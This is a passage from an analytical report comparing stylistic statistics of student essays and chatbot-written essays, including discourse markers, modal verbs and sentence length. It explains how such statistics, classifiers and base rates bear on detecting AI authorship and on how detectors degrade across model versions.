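| Markers per 100 words | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

The students and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly in their use of discourse markers (p = 0.150). GPT-4 used significantly fewer markers than both the students (d = 0.98) and GPT-3.5 (d = 0.85).

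GPT-3.5 used 9 per cent fewer discourse markers per sentence than the students (d ≈ 0.2), but almost a fifth fewer per 100 words (d ≈ 0.5). The per-sentence gap is smaller because GPT-3.5 wrote longer sentences. With 90 essays in each group, the difference per 100 words would probably be statistically significant.

A single essay's rate of discourse markers is weak evidence of AI authorship, even for GPT-4. Suppose a teacher flags every essay with fewer than 0.465 markers per sentence, the midpoint between the students' average and GPT-4's. If the rates follow bell curves, this would catch about 73 per cent of GPT-4's essays but only 39 per cent of GPT-3.5's, and it would wrongly flag about 33 per cent of the students'.

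### "Moreover", "furthermore" and "however"

Some research supports the belief that chatbots overuse linking words. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Does ChatGPT make the grade?* lists overuse of words like "however" among the hallmarks of ChatGPT's style. But according to Busby's (2024) *How teachers can tell if a student has used ChatGPT*, the researchers compared essays that only three first-year undergraduates wrote with ChatGPT's help with 164 essays by candidates for the IGCSE, a school exam usually taken at about 16. Undergraduates may well use "however" more than school pupils do, with or without a chatbot.

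A larger comparison found the opposite for "however". Nkhobo and Chaka (2026), in *A Corpus-Assisted Comparative Analysis of Adversative Conjunctions in Student and ChatGPT Essays*, counted uses of four contrast words in 50 essays by first-year students at a South African university and 50 by GPT-4. All the essays answered the same question about technology in education, with a 500-word limit.

| | Students | GPT-4 |
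|---|---|---|
| but | 43 | 2 |
| however | 45 | 11 |
| while | 41 | 111 |
| yet | 1 | 0 |
| All four | 130 | 124 |

The totals are almost equal, but the students divided their uses about evenly among three words, and 90 per cent of GPT-4's are "while". GPT-4 used "however" 11 times, each time in the closing paragraph of a different essay. Nine of those essays are among the last 11 by number. If the researchers numbered the essays in the order they generated them, GPT-4's habits may have shifted during the session, and the 50 essays would not be fully independent samples.

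Bagni (2025), in *Writing with a Reader in Mind*, counted a wider range of words in essays that 58 Italian undergraduates wrote by hand in an English exam. Each essay was about 200 words long. For comparison, Bagni generated 12 essays from the exam titles with the free versions of ChatGPT (labelled 4.0) and DeepSeek-V3. Transitions, words that link one step of an argument to the next, occurred 17.2 times per 1,000 tokens in the students' essays and 10.8 times in the chatbots'.

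The table shows the transitions in one of the exam's three essay types, the argument essay. There are 20 such essays by students and 4 by chatbots. (The article's own table has the headings of two columns swapped, as its totals show.)

| | Students: uses | Students: per 1,000 tokens | Chatbots: uses | Chatbots: per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 27 | 5.8 | 4 | 4.7 |
| because | 24 | 5.1 | 0 | 0 |
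| but | 23 | 4.9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| so | 13 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| however | 4 | 0.9 | 2 | 2.4 |
| while | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| moreover | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| furthermore | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| All transitions, including others | 113 | 24.2 | 16 | 18.9 |

These figures suggest how the teachers' impression and the main study can both be right. The chatbots used fewer transitions overall because they rarely wrote "because", "but" and "so", which readers hardly notice. The formal words "however", "moreover", "furthermore" and "thus" therefore made up a larger share of the chatbots' transitions (5 of 16) than of the students' (6 of 113).

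The choice of words to count can reverse the result. Without "and", "because", "but" and "so", the students' rate falls to 5.6 per 1,000 tokens and the chatbots' only to 13.0, so the chatbots appear to use transitions more than twice as often. With just 16 uses by chatbots, neither order is certain, and the rates for "moreover" and "furthermore" are each based on a single use.

Transition use also depends on the type of essay. In essays that compared two situations, the students and the chatbots used transitions about equally often (5.4 and 5.6 per 1,000 tokens), but in discussion essays the students used them far more (22.3 against 8.5). The students' rate varied more than fourfold between tasks, a larger difference than the gap between students and chatbots in any of the three tasks. Their teacher had told them to concentrate on coherence and cohesion, which may have raised their rates.

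### "In conclusion"

All 180 ChatGPT essays in the main study, written by two models on 90 topics, began their last section with "In conclusion". If the models had left out the phrase in more than about 1.7 per cent of their essays, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of finding it in all 180. So an essay without the phrase almost certainly didn't come unedited from ChatGPT as it was in March 2023, with Herbold's prompt. This result is weak evidence about essays from other models or prompts, and a student can easily delete the phrase.

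Finding "In conclusion" is much weaker evidence, because many students learn to end an essay this way. The main study reports that the students' essays followed the expected structure more loosely, but not how many contained the phrase. If 30 per cent of students use it and a chatbot wrote one essay in 20 in a class, only about 15 per cent of the essays with the phrase would be the chatbot's.

Across Bagni's three essay types, 10 of the 12 chatbot essays (83 per cent) and 49 of the 58 student essays (84 per cent) contained at least one phrase that marked a stage of the text, such as "firstly" or "to conclude". In the four chatbot essays of the comparison type, "in conclusion" was the only such phrase. In the argument essays, only students announced what they were about to do, as in "I am going to explain my point of view".

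### Fewer markers, higher marks for logic

Herbold and colleagues expected essays with more discourse markers to get higher marks for logic and composition. They found a weak negative correlation (r = −0.14). They suggest that ChatGPT puts each argument in its own paragraph, which makes the structure clear and reduces the need for markers.

However, the correlation may not reflect a link between markers and logic within any one group of essays. The teachers gave the students' essays an average of 3.64 for logic, GPT-3.5's 4.29 and GPT-4's 4.64, while the number of markers per sentence fell from 0.57 to 0.52 to 0.36. Even if markers and logic scores were unrelated within each group, these differences between the groups would produce a correlation of about −0.13 across all the essays, which is almost exactly the published figure. To find out whether markers make an essay seem less logical,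 the researchers would have to calculate the correlation separately for each group.

Paragraph structure is also an incomplete explanation, because only GPT-4 used far fewer markers per sentence than the students, although the article describes both models' essays as rigidly structured. The researchers did not report how many paragraphs each essay had, so they could not test the idea directly.

Dense sentences may also explain why the models use fewer markers. "Students work harder because they want to win" needs a marker, but "Competition increases student motivation" expresses a similar idea without one. In the main study, nominalisations rise from the students to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and markers fall in the same order. *Dense and Disconnected* (Markey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared early ChatGPT texts in two genres with the work of novice and published academic writers. The generated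 texts contained denser information, but often read as "empty" and closed to dialogue with the reader. This fits the idea that dense noun phrases replaced links between clauses, but the study did not test that idea, and its findings may not apply to later models.

### Organising the text and addressing the reader

Discourse markers are part of what linguists call metadiscourse, language that guides readers through a text instead of adding to its content. The linguist Ken Hyland's 2005 framework divides metadiscourse into interactive and interactional types. Interactive metadiscourse organises the text with transitions ("moreover"), frame markers ("in conclusion"), references to other parts of the text ("as noted above"), rephrasings and examples, and mentions of sources. Interactional metadiscourse includes hedges, boosters and ways of addressing the reader.

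In *Rhetorical distinctions*, Jiang and Hyland found that ChatGPT's essays relied on transitions and references to other parts of the text, but had significantly fewer interactional features than essays by British students. Hyland (2026), in *Rethinking AI in writing pedagogy*, summarises this and four related studies of the same 290 essays. ChatGPT often added points with "moreover" and "in addition" and announced its plan with phrases such as "this essay will". The students used a wider range of linking phrases, including ones that rephrase a point or change the subject.

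This need not contradict the main study, in which GPT-4 used fewer markers, because an essay can rely heavily on "moreover" and still contain few markers in total. The students also differed, since Herbold's were learners of English and Hyland's were British.

The prompt may also have contributed, but published accounts of it disagree. In Hyland's summary, ChatGPT was given the role of a competent university student. Jiang and Hyland's article on stance, which names the model as GPT-4, describes the same essays but gives the role as an expert in academic writing. A model in the role of an expert might well use more formal links.

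Bagni's results agree with Jiang and Hyland's on interactional features. The 58 students addressed or involved the reader 360 times, compared with 4 times in the 12 chatbot essays. A word such as "you" or an inclusive "we" appeared in 46 of the students' essays and in none of the chatbots'. Bagni concludes that interactive features do little to separate students from chatbots and that the real difference is in how writers involve their readers.

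### Recurring word sequences

Researchers can look for fixed phrases without first drawing up a list. A program records every three-word sequence in a text, so "the role of schools" yields "the role of" and "role of schools". Linguists use the term "lexical bundles" for sequences that recur often, usually in several texts.

Jiang and Hyland (2024), in *Does ChatGPT argue like students?*, found that ChatGPT used three-word bundles less often than the students did in the same essays. More of its bundles were built around nouns and prepositions, such as "the role of", while the students used more that contained a clause or expressed a view, such as "it is important to note" and "in my opinion".

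Jiang and Hyland also found a higher type-token ratio for ChatGPT's bundles and took this as a sign that they were more rigid and formulaic. The ratio suggests the opposite, because a higher ratio means that each bundle is repeated less on average. If students used 100 different bundles 1,000 times in total and ChatGPT used 75 different bundles 600 times, ChatGPT would have the higher ratio (0.125 against 0.10) because it would use each bundle 8 times on average, compared with 10 for the students. The ratio also tends to rise when there are fewer uses to count, as it does for single words in a short essay. The evidence from bundle types that ChatGPT's phrasing is impersonal is stronger than the evidence from the ratio that its phrasing is rigid.

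Other research points to more repetition in AI text, so a model can use few common academic phrases and still repeat its own. The survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc cites two studies in which some sequences of three or more words were more frequent in AI text than in human text, and one in which models repeated long patterns of word classes more often.

### How the lists compare

Most of these studies used GPT-4, but they counted different words:

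| | What the researchers counted | Result for the models |
|---|---|---|
| Herbold and colleagues | Penn Discourse Treebank list without ambiguous words | GPT-3.5 similar to students per sentence, GPT-4 far lower |
| Nkhobo and Chaka | "but", "however", "while", "yet" | GPT-4 similar in total, with 90 per cent "while" |
| Bagni | Hyland's transitions, checked by hand, plus learners' own phrases | ChatGPT and DeepSeek-V3 lower |
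| Jiang and Hyland | Hyland's categories of metadiscourse | GPT-4 reliant on transitions, weak on interaction |

Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey contains the same disagreement. They report that discourse markers seem rarer and more repetitive in AI text, citing Herbold's study and one other, but they also cite a 2025 study that found heavy reliance on cohesive devices. Studies that counted individual words found fewer uses of "however", "but", "although" and "because" in AI text. Bagni's counts agree on "but" and "because", but the chatbots used "however" more often in the argument essays.

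Checking by hand also changes the count. Bagni included "it is to say", a student's literal translation of an Italian phrase, because it served the same purpose as a standard expression. A program searching for a fixed list of phrases would have missed it, and would also miss a misspelt opinion marker.

### Newer models

Few studies count linking words in essays by models from 2025 and 2026. The closest is Colando and colleagues' study of statistics reports, which included text from GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. "Discourse particles" in this study are conversational words such as "well", "now" and "anyway" at the start of a clause, not linking words like "moreover". They were among the features that contributed most to distinguishing students' reports, expert writing and the models' text. Students' use of them rose by only 0.10 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release.

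*Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics* (Pham, 2026) compared 100 articles by people with 100 by ChatGPT and found that ChatGPT used frame markers more often. In Bagni's short essays, the rates were almost equal (6.3 per 1,000 tokens for the chatbots and 6.2 for the students). The two results do not conflict, because a research article has many more sections to introduce and close than a 200-word essay, but a rate from one genre does not reliably predict the rate in the other.

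## Combining the statistics to judge one essay

The students in the main study used more modal verbs than GPT-4, with a Cohen's d of 1.08. This counts as a large difference, but it is much less useful for judging who wrote a particular essay than the word "large" suggests.

### From an average difference to a verdict

Suppose a statistic follows a bell curve in both groups, with the same standard deviation. Put the human average at 0 and the AI average at d, in units of that standard deviation. If both kinds of essay are equally common, the best cut-off is halfway between the averages. It misjudges an essay only when the essay lies more than d/2 from its own group's average in the direction of the other group, so the share of correct verdicts is

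accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its average. For modals, Φ(0.54) = 0.705, so the verdict is right about 70 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

This cut-off wrongly flags about 30 per cent of honest students, which no school would accept. To flag only 1 per cent of them, the cut-off has to lie 2.33 standard deviations from the human average. The share of AI essays it then catches is

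true positive rate = Φ(d − 2.33)

For modals this is Φ(−1.25), or 11 per cent.

The share of flagged essays that a chatbot wrote depends on the base rate, the share of AI essays in the whole pile. If GPT-4 wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, the strict rule flags 21 of them and wrongly flags 8 of the 800 human-written essays. More than a quarter of the accused students are therefore innocent, and 179 generated essays pass. If GPT-4 wrote only 50, the rule would flag about 5 of them and 9 or 10 human-written essays.

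The halfway cut-off is worse. When 200 of the essays are generated, it flags 141 of them, along with 236 honest ones. It classifies about 70 per cent of the essays correctly, but flagging none would classify 80 per cent correctly.

The table repeats this calculation for other values of d, including the four thresholds Herbold and colleagues use for small, medium, large and very large effects. The last column assumes a 1 per cent false positive rate and that one essay in five is AI-generated.

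| d | Accuracy of the halfway cut-off | AI essays caught at a 1% false positive rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (small) | 54% | 2% | 70% |
| 0.5 (medium) | 60% | 3% | 54% |
| 0.8 (large) | 66% | 6% | 39% |
| 1.2 (very large) | 73% | 13% | 24% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 37% | 10% |
| 3.0 | 93% | 75% | 5% |

For modals, even these modest figures are too optimistic. The formula uses a pooled standard deviation of 4.37, but the students' counts had a standard deviation of 5.30 and GPT-4's only 3.18. With the pooled value, the strict cut-off is 0.7 modals, so the rule flags only essays with no modal verbs. With the students' own standard deviation, the cut-off would be −1.5, and the rule would never flag an essay. Herbold and colleagues acknowledge that their data are not perfectly normal, and modal counts clearly are not, since they cannot fall below zero. Adjusted for the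 students' longer essays, d is also only about 0.55. The rule would then be 61 per cent accurate and catch 4 per cent of GPT-4's essays at a 1 per cent false positive rate.

### Several measures at once

Weak evidence adds up if the pieces are independent. The best combined score multiplies each standardised statistic by its own d and adds the results. On that score, the gap between the two groups is the sum of the squared d values, and the standard deviation is the square root of that sum. Dividing one by the other gives the combined effect size:

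D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₖ²)

Five of the seven measures in the main study suit this calculation for comparing students' essays with GPT-4's: lexical diversity (0.60), clauses (0.54), nominalisations (1.35), modals (1.08) and discourse markers (0.98). The squares of these values add up to 4.60, so D is about 2.1. The halfway cut-off would then be right 86 per cent of the time, and the strict one would catch 43 per cent of GPT-4's essays. Of the 1,000 essays in the example, the strict cut-off would correctly flag 86 and wrongly flag 8.

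The calculation leaves out tree depth, where the difference fell just short of significance, and epistemic markers such as "I think", which had the largest d (1.53). The distribution of epistemic markers is far from a bell curve because many students' essays contain none, so no cut-off on that measure alone can detect GPT-4's essays and keep the false positive rate at 1 per cent.

Real measures are not independent. For two measures with correlation r within each group, the combined effect size is

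D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²)

GPT-4 scored higher than the students on nominalisations (1.35) and clauses (0.54). If the two measures were uncorrelated, D would be 1.45. But a correlation of r = 0.4 is plausible, because both tend to rise with sentence length. D would then be 1.35, the same as for nominalisations alone, so counting clauses would add nothing.

Correlation between measures can also help separate the two groups. GPT-4 used more nominalisations than the students but fewer modals. If writers who use more of one also tended to use more of the other (say r = 0.3), an essay with many nominalisations and few modals would be unusual for a student, and D for the pair would rise from 1.73 to 2.06. The main study's tables don't include correlations between the measures, so the true combined value could be above or below 2.1.

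### Logistic regression

Researchers rarely combine d values by hand. They train a classifier on labelled texts, and the simplest common one is logistic regression. It first standardises each statistic x by subtracting the average in the training data and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives z. It then calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + βₖzₖ))

where p is the estimated probability that a chatbot wrote the text. Training chooses the coefficients β that make the known labels as probable as possible. The sum in the exponent is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so each coefficient shows how much one standard deviation of a statistic moves the verdict. Because the program fits all the coefficients together, two overlapping measures share the weight instead of counting the same evidence twice.

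With equal bell curves and distances measured from the halfway point, the coefficient of a single statistic is its d, which is negative for modals because GPT-4 uses fewer. In the main study, d for modals is −1.08 and the halfway point is 8.48 per essay. An essay with 3 modals is 1.25 pooled standard deviations below that point, which adds −1.08 × −1.25 = 1.35 to the sum. The odds that GPT-4 wrote it are then e^1.35, or 3.9 to 1, so p is 79 per cent.

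Suppose the same essay has 1.2 nominalisations per sentence, a little below the halfway point of 1.40. That contributes −0.53, and if the two measures are independent, p falls to 70 per cent. Both figures assume that a chatbot wrote half of the essays. In a class where it wrote one in five, the odds are a quarter as high, and p is only 36 per cent. A detector trained on equal numbers of human and AI texts will therefore overstate the probability in most classrooms.

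There are two common ways to measure how much a feature matters to such a classifier. Coefficient importance is the absolute value of the feature's β. Permutation importance is the accuracy the classifier loses when someone shuffles the feature's values among the texts, which destroys the information in them but leaves their average and spread unchanged. The two measures can give different results. If two features carry much the same information, shuffling either one lowers accuracy only a little, because the classifier can still use the other.

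### Eight models and five kinds of text

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, researchers at Boston University applied logistic regression to about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 texts by eight open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS families. The texts were Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and short stories, not student essays.

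The researchers started with 26 statistics and removed those that duplicated others, for example when two had a correlation above 0.9. The 14 that remained include words per sentence, tree depth, the share of long words, punctuation, two readability scores, word-frequency entropy and lexical diversity, measured as the plain type-token ratio. They trained the classifier on 80 per cent of a sample with equal numbers of human and AI texts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times.

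| Texts in training and test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All models and all kinds of text | 91.7% |
| One kind of text, all models | 92.6% to 95.8% |
| One model, all kinds of text: GPT-OSS 120B | 79.5% |
| One model, all kinds of text: the other seven | 92.5% to 99.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash (smaller separate test) | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (smaller separate test) | 78.6% |

Converting accuracy to d gives a rough idea of what these figures mean for a single text. On a separate test set, the general classifier was 93.4 per cent accurate, which corresponds to a d of 3.0. At that d, the bell-curve formula predicts that the classifier would catch 75 per cent of the AI texts at a 1 per cent false positive rate. The researchers measured 80.1 per cent, so the formula was fairly close. For GPT-OSS 120B, it predicts a catch rate of only about 25 per cent. These figures are all for text written entirely by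 a model, and the classifier was much weaker at recognising human text that a model had edited.

To find the steadiest signals, the researchers calculated permutation importance in 14 settings (all texts together, each of the five kinds and each of the eight models) and divided each feature's average by its standard deviation. Lexical diversity and entropy, both higher in AI text, scored highest. They were among the five most important features in 13 and 12 of the settings, respectively. The two work well as a pair because a longer text tends to have higher entropy but a lower type-token ratio. A text that is high on both for its length has a more varied vocabulary.

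Neither measure corrects for text length, but the result doesn't seem to depend on length. Removing the word and sentence counts lowered accuracy only from 91.7 to 91.0 per cent. When the researchers sorted the texts into four groups by length and trained a classifier for each, accuracy stayed between 90 and 95 per cent, and lexical diversity was the most important feature in every group.

The steady signals do not hold for every model. Shuffling the lexical diversity values barely reduced accuracy for GPT-OSS 120B, which the classifier recognised mainly by how unevenly it used different words. Entropy was not among the top five features for Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5.4-mini. For GPT-5.4-mini, the most useful feature was the percentage of consonants among all characters, which probably reflects formatting, digits and punctuation as much as word choice.

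It is also unclear how much harder the two closed models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, are to detect. Their tests used a smaller set of prompts, so part of the apparent gap may come from the sample. In another small test, the researchers generated 1,000 new texts with Llama 3.1 8B at the same setting as in the main experiment, and accuracy was 80.7 per cent instead of 97.8. They warn that these figures are not directly comparable with the main results.

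El Attar and colleagues' results support the emphasis on vocabulary. They tested a much longer list of 284 features on 30 models and ten kinds of text, again without student essays. Removing the three vocabulary features cut macro F1, which averages the classifier's performance on human and AI texts, from 83 to 69 per cent, while removing any other group lowered it by less than 2 points. On unfamiliar kinds of text by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6, a classifier using only the three vocabulary features scored 89 per cent, compared with 81 for one using all 284. Adding features can therefore make a classifier worse if they reflect the training texts rather than AI writing in general.

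### Classifiers built for essays

Most classifiers for student essays come from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, a graduate admissions test. ETS has many essays that people wrote under supervision and a program called e-rater that scores them. E-rater measures features such as grammatical errors, word length and the number and length of "discourse units", passages that serve as an introduction, a main point and so on.

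*Detection of AI-generated Essays in Writing Assessments* (Yan, Fauss and colleagues, 2023) is an early example, from before ChatGPT essays were common. The researchers compared 4,000 essays by test takers with 4,000 by GPT-3 on the same four questions. Test takers usually can't paste text into the exam software, so the researchers added typing errors to 2 per cent of the words in the AI essays to imitate copying by hand. A support vector classifier, which can draw a curved boundary between groups, reached about 96 per cent accuracy with nearly 200 e-rater features. Three features were enough for 90 per cent, and the gains levelled off after about 15.

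ETS doesn't name the best features, to avoid helping cheats. It publishes averages for three unnamed ones, and on each, human and GPT-3 essays differ by a Cohen's d of only about 0.1. If the classifier's success depended on features like these, it must have used differences in spread or unusual combinations of values, which Cohen's d does not measure.

Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, used only seven e-rater features. For each of ten models, they compared 200 generated essays on two GRE questions with 200 essays that people wrote in 2021. They classified the essays with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. When the AI essays used for training and testing came from the same model, accuracy ranged from 94.8 per cent for the first Llama model to 99.5 per cent for Gemini 1.5.

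Word length helps explain why these results look far better than the 86 per cent estimated from the main study. GPT-4o's words averaged 5.90 letters and the test takers' 5.11. The published standard errors imply that average word length had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 letters within each group, so d is about 3.8, and word length alone would classify about 97 per cent of essays correctly. This effect is about two and a half times as large as the largest student–GPT-4 effect in the main study, probably in large part because of the set-up. Every essay answered one of two questions, and the model wrote 100 answers to each from an identical prompt, whereas the main study had 90 topics and one essay per topic from each source.

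*Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) is a newer study with a more varied set of essays. It used 5,745 essays that people wrote at test centres for an English proficiency exam, on 20 questions, and 6,000 essays each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The AI essays came from 15 prompts per question, which varied the requested length, the amount of detail and the opinion to defend. The classifier used ten e-rater features and perplexity, so it did not rely on style statistics alone. After training on essays by both models, it wrongly flagged 41 of 1,000 human essays and missed 29 of 1,000 by GPT-3.5 and 26 of 1,000 by GPT-4.

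In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 30 countable features of essays, news and fiction. The AI texts came from GPT-4o and other models, some of which were instructed to disguise their style. Logistic regression was 94.1 per cent accurate overall but wrongly flagged 10.1 per cent of the human texts as AI-generated. These errors had less effect on overall accuracy because about three-fifths of the texts were AI-generated.

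The table applies the error rates to a hypothetical school where a chatbot wrote one essay in five. The false positive rates for Zhong and colleagues are calculated from their published accuracy and recall.

| Study and AI model | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed | Share of flags that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 4.5% | 4.0% | 16% |
| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 9% |
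| Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4o | 1.0% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Zu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 14% |
| Pudasaini and colleagues, support vector machine | 6.0% | 2.0% | 20% |
| Pudasaini and colleagues, logistic regression | 10.1% | 3.2% | 29% |

The figures for Zhong's models rest on very few errors. For GPT-4o, the 1.0 per cent error rate means 2 of 200 human essays were misclassified, and the true rate could easily be 3 per cent. In all three ETS studies, the test essays answered the same questions as the training essays. A testing company can arrange this because it sets the questions and can generate its own AI answers, but a teacher who sets a new question has no such training data.

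A statistic can be higher for human writing in one collection of texts and higher for AI writing in another. In the collection that Pudasaini and colleagues trained on, people used more modals than the AI models (1.5 against 0.9 per 100 words) and more discourse markers, and their type-token ratio was lower. In a second collection, which also includes student essays, all three differences were reversed, with people using 1.2 modals per 100 words against the models' 1.4. A classifier trained on the first collection therefore weights all three measures in the wrong direction for the second. Logistic regression's F1 score, which balances wrong flags against missed AI texts, fell from 95 to 77 per cent on the second collection.

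Classifiers based on style statistics are also less accurate than neural networks that read the text itself. Yan and colleagues and Zu and colleagues both trained one such network, RoBERTa, on the same essays. Yan's misclassified only 4 of 1,600 test essays. Zu's, trained on essays from both models, wrongly flagged 9 of 1,000 human essays, compared with 41 for the feature-based classifier, and missed 1 of the 2,000 AI essays. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, describes the choice as one between the slightly higher accuracy of a neural network and a verdict that people can inspect.

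Hao also warns that accuracy drops sharply on short texts and that two detectors may disagree about the same essay. Hao suggests collecting other evidence, such as a record of the student's keystrokes or writing done under supervision.

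## Whether the statistics hold across model versions

OpenAI released eight versions in its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and the summer of 2026, all newer than the two models in the main study.

Results from one model version may not hold for the next. The difference between AI and student essays can reverse, as it did for lexical diversity, which was lower than the students' in GPT-3.5's essays and higher in GPT-4's. Even when a statistic keeps its direction, other features of the writing can change so much that a detector trained on older models' essays misses those from newer ones. Retraining may fix this, but it can also make the detector flag more human-written essays as AI-generated.

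### The direction of each statistic

For five of the main study's seven measures, essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ from human essays in the same direction. The exceptions are lexical diversity and modal verbs per 100 words.

Even where a gap between human and AI essays has the same direction for both models, its size differs, so a cut-off that works for one model is wrong for the other. The study covers only these two models, so it cannot show whether the direction holds for later ones.

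*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compares two generations of models, but on news writing rather than essays. The researchers collected opening paragraphs from the New York Times and had models write their own from the headline and the paragraph's first three words. The six older models were versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral. The six newer ones were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, a later Mistral and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

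| | Tokens per sentence | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 2023 | 22.3 | 33% |
| Older models | 18.2 to 19.4 | 35% to 39% |
| New York Times, 2025 | 22.2 | 32% |
| Newer models | 25.6 to 29.9 | 1% to 4% |

The figures above come from the article's table, but its text gives 22 to 29 tokens for the newer models. The journalists' sentence length hardly changed, while the models went from writing shorter sentences than the journalists to writing longer ones. A rule that treated short sentences as a sign of AI would have worked on the older models but missed the newer ones.

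The two groups also differ in tuning and prompting. The older models were base models, while the newer ones were tuned and prompted to act as a professional journalist and write one paragraph of several sentences. These differences seem to matter a great deal. Between the two Mistral models, the average rose from 18.4 to 25.9 tokens, and size cannot explain the rise because both have 7 billion parameters.

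ChatGPT has been a tuned model since its release, and GPT-3.5 already wrote longer sentences than the students in the main study. The news result is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT's sentences have grown longer across versions.

The near absence of short sentences may be more useful to a teacher than average sentence length. If sentence lengths were independent, the chance of a 13-sentence text containing no short sentences would be less than 1 per cent at the newspaper's rate and 59 per cent at a rate of 4 per cent. But students may write fewer short sentences than journalists do, so these figures shouldn't be applied to essays until someone has counted how often short sentences appear in them.

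The same study found less grammatical diversity in the newer models, even though recent chatbots have high MTLD scores, which measure variety of vocabulary. The researchers parsed the texts with a hand-built computer grammar of English, which gives every word a "lexical type" that describes how it combines with other words. "Said" in "Critics said the plan had failed" has a different type from "undermines" in "the plan undermines workers' rights". A text can use a hundred different adjectives and still have little variety of types. The newer models relied on plain adjectives, common nouns and verbs with a simple object, and used fewer names and reporting verbs than journalists did.

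### Biber's dimensions

Single features are erratic, so some linguists count many of them and look for groups that rise and fall together. Douglas Biber did this in 1988 with 67 grammatical and lexical features and found six dimensions of style. One runs from "involved" writing, which often uses present-tense verbs, the word "you" and verbs such as "believe", to "informational" writing, which seldom does.

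*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* applies the six dimensions to 16 models, from the old base model davinci-002 to GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Each model was given the first 500 words of a text from a collection of British English and continued it. The researchers compared the model's continuation with the author's. Because people's style also changes within a text, the researchers divided each model's shift by a measure of the normal difference between the two halves of a human text.

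Most models became more informational, and all became more explicit, which in Biber's scheme means more nominalisations and joined phrases, and fewer references to time and place such as "here" and "yesterday". The models hardly changed on two other dimensions, one of which separates narrative from other writing. The shift towards explicitness agrees with the main study's finding on nominalisations and extends it to models from several companies, though none as recent as GPT-5.

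Two details of the benchmark help to explain the news study. The base model davinci-002 imitated the human authors' explicitness well, while most tuned models did not, and the researchers note that Reinhart and colleagues (2025) also found base models closer to human style. Tuning therefore probably accounts for part of what looks like a change between generations. The benchmark also found that when GPT-3.5 was given ChatGPT's long set of standing instructions, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to that of GPT-3.5 with a short instruction. A researcher who changes the prompt and the model together could easily mistake one effect for the other.

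### Detectors that meet a new model

Hao tested whether a detector trained on one model's essays works on another's. Seven OpenAI models each answered two public GRE questions 200 times per question, with instructions to write about 500 words. For each model, Hao trained a detector on 300 of its essays and 100 by people, then tested it on 100 essays from each of the seven models and 100 by other people.

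The detectors for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini each worked on essays from the other four models, with AUCs above 0.8 and often above 0.9. The detector for o4-mini, another reasoning model, also worked on GPT-5 essays, and vice versa. But both did poorly on essays from the first five models, and the detectors for those five did poorly on essays from o4-mini and GPT-5.

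These detectors used perplexity rather than counts of style features. Hao calculated it for each essay and each sentence with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and gave the detectors summary figures such as the median and the extremes. The break therefore shows that essays by o4-mini and GPT-5 differ from older ones in how predictable they are to GPT-2, but not that their sentence length or use of modal verbs changed. Vocabulary may explain some of the difference, since o4-mini repeated words least of the four models Kendro and colleagues tested, and text that repeats less is harder to predict. Hao did not test this explanation.

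Every test used the same 100 human essays, which is too few to show how the detectors would perform at a threshold a school could accept.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, set such a threshold for scientific abstracts and tested many more model versions. They had 23 versions rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts published in PNAS between 2009 and 2018. Fourteen versions came from OpenAI, four from Meta and five from Alibaba, and all were released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each model reduced the abstract to a list of points, then expanded the list into a new abstract.

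The detectors were RoBERTa networks. The researchers set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of human abstracts it had not seen in training. Detectors tested on the same model version they were trained on caught a median of 99.9 per cent of generated abstracts across the 23 versions.

When a new model version comes out, a journal or school usually has only text from older versions to train a detector on. Detectors trained this way caught more than 85 per cent of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor. They failed on the other two, GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta that anyone can download.

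| Detector and training material | GPT-5 rewrites caught | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, trained on the version itself | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Neural network, trained on the company's earlier versions | 26.6% | 3.8% |
| The same, with 5% false positives allowed | 57.9% | 14.0% |
| Word-frequency detector, trained on earlier versions | 4.4% | 1.8% |

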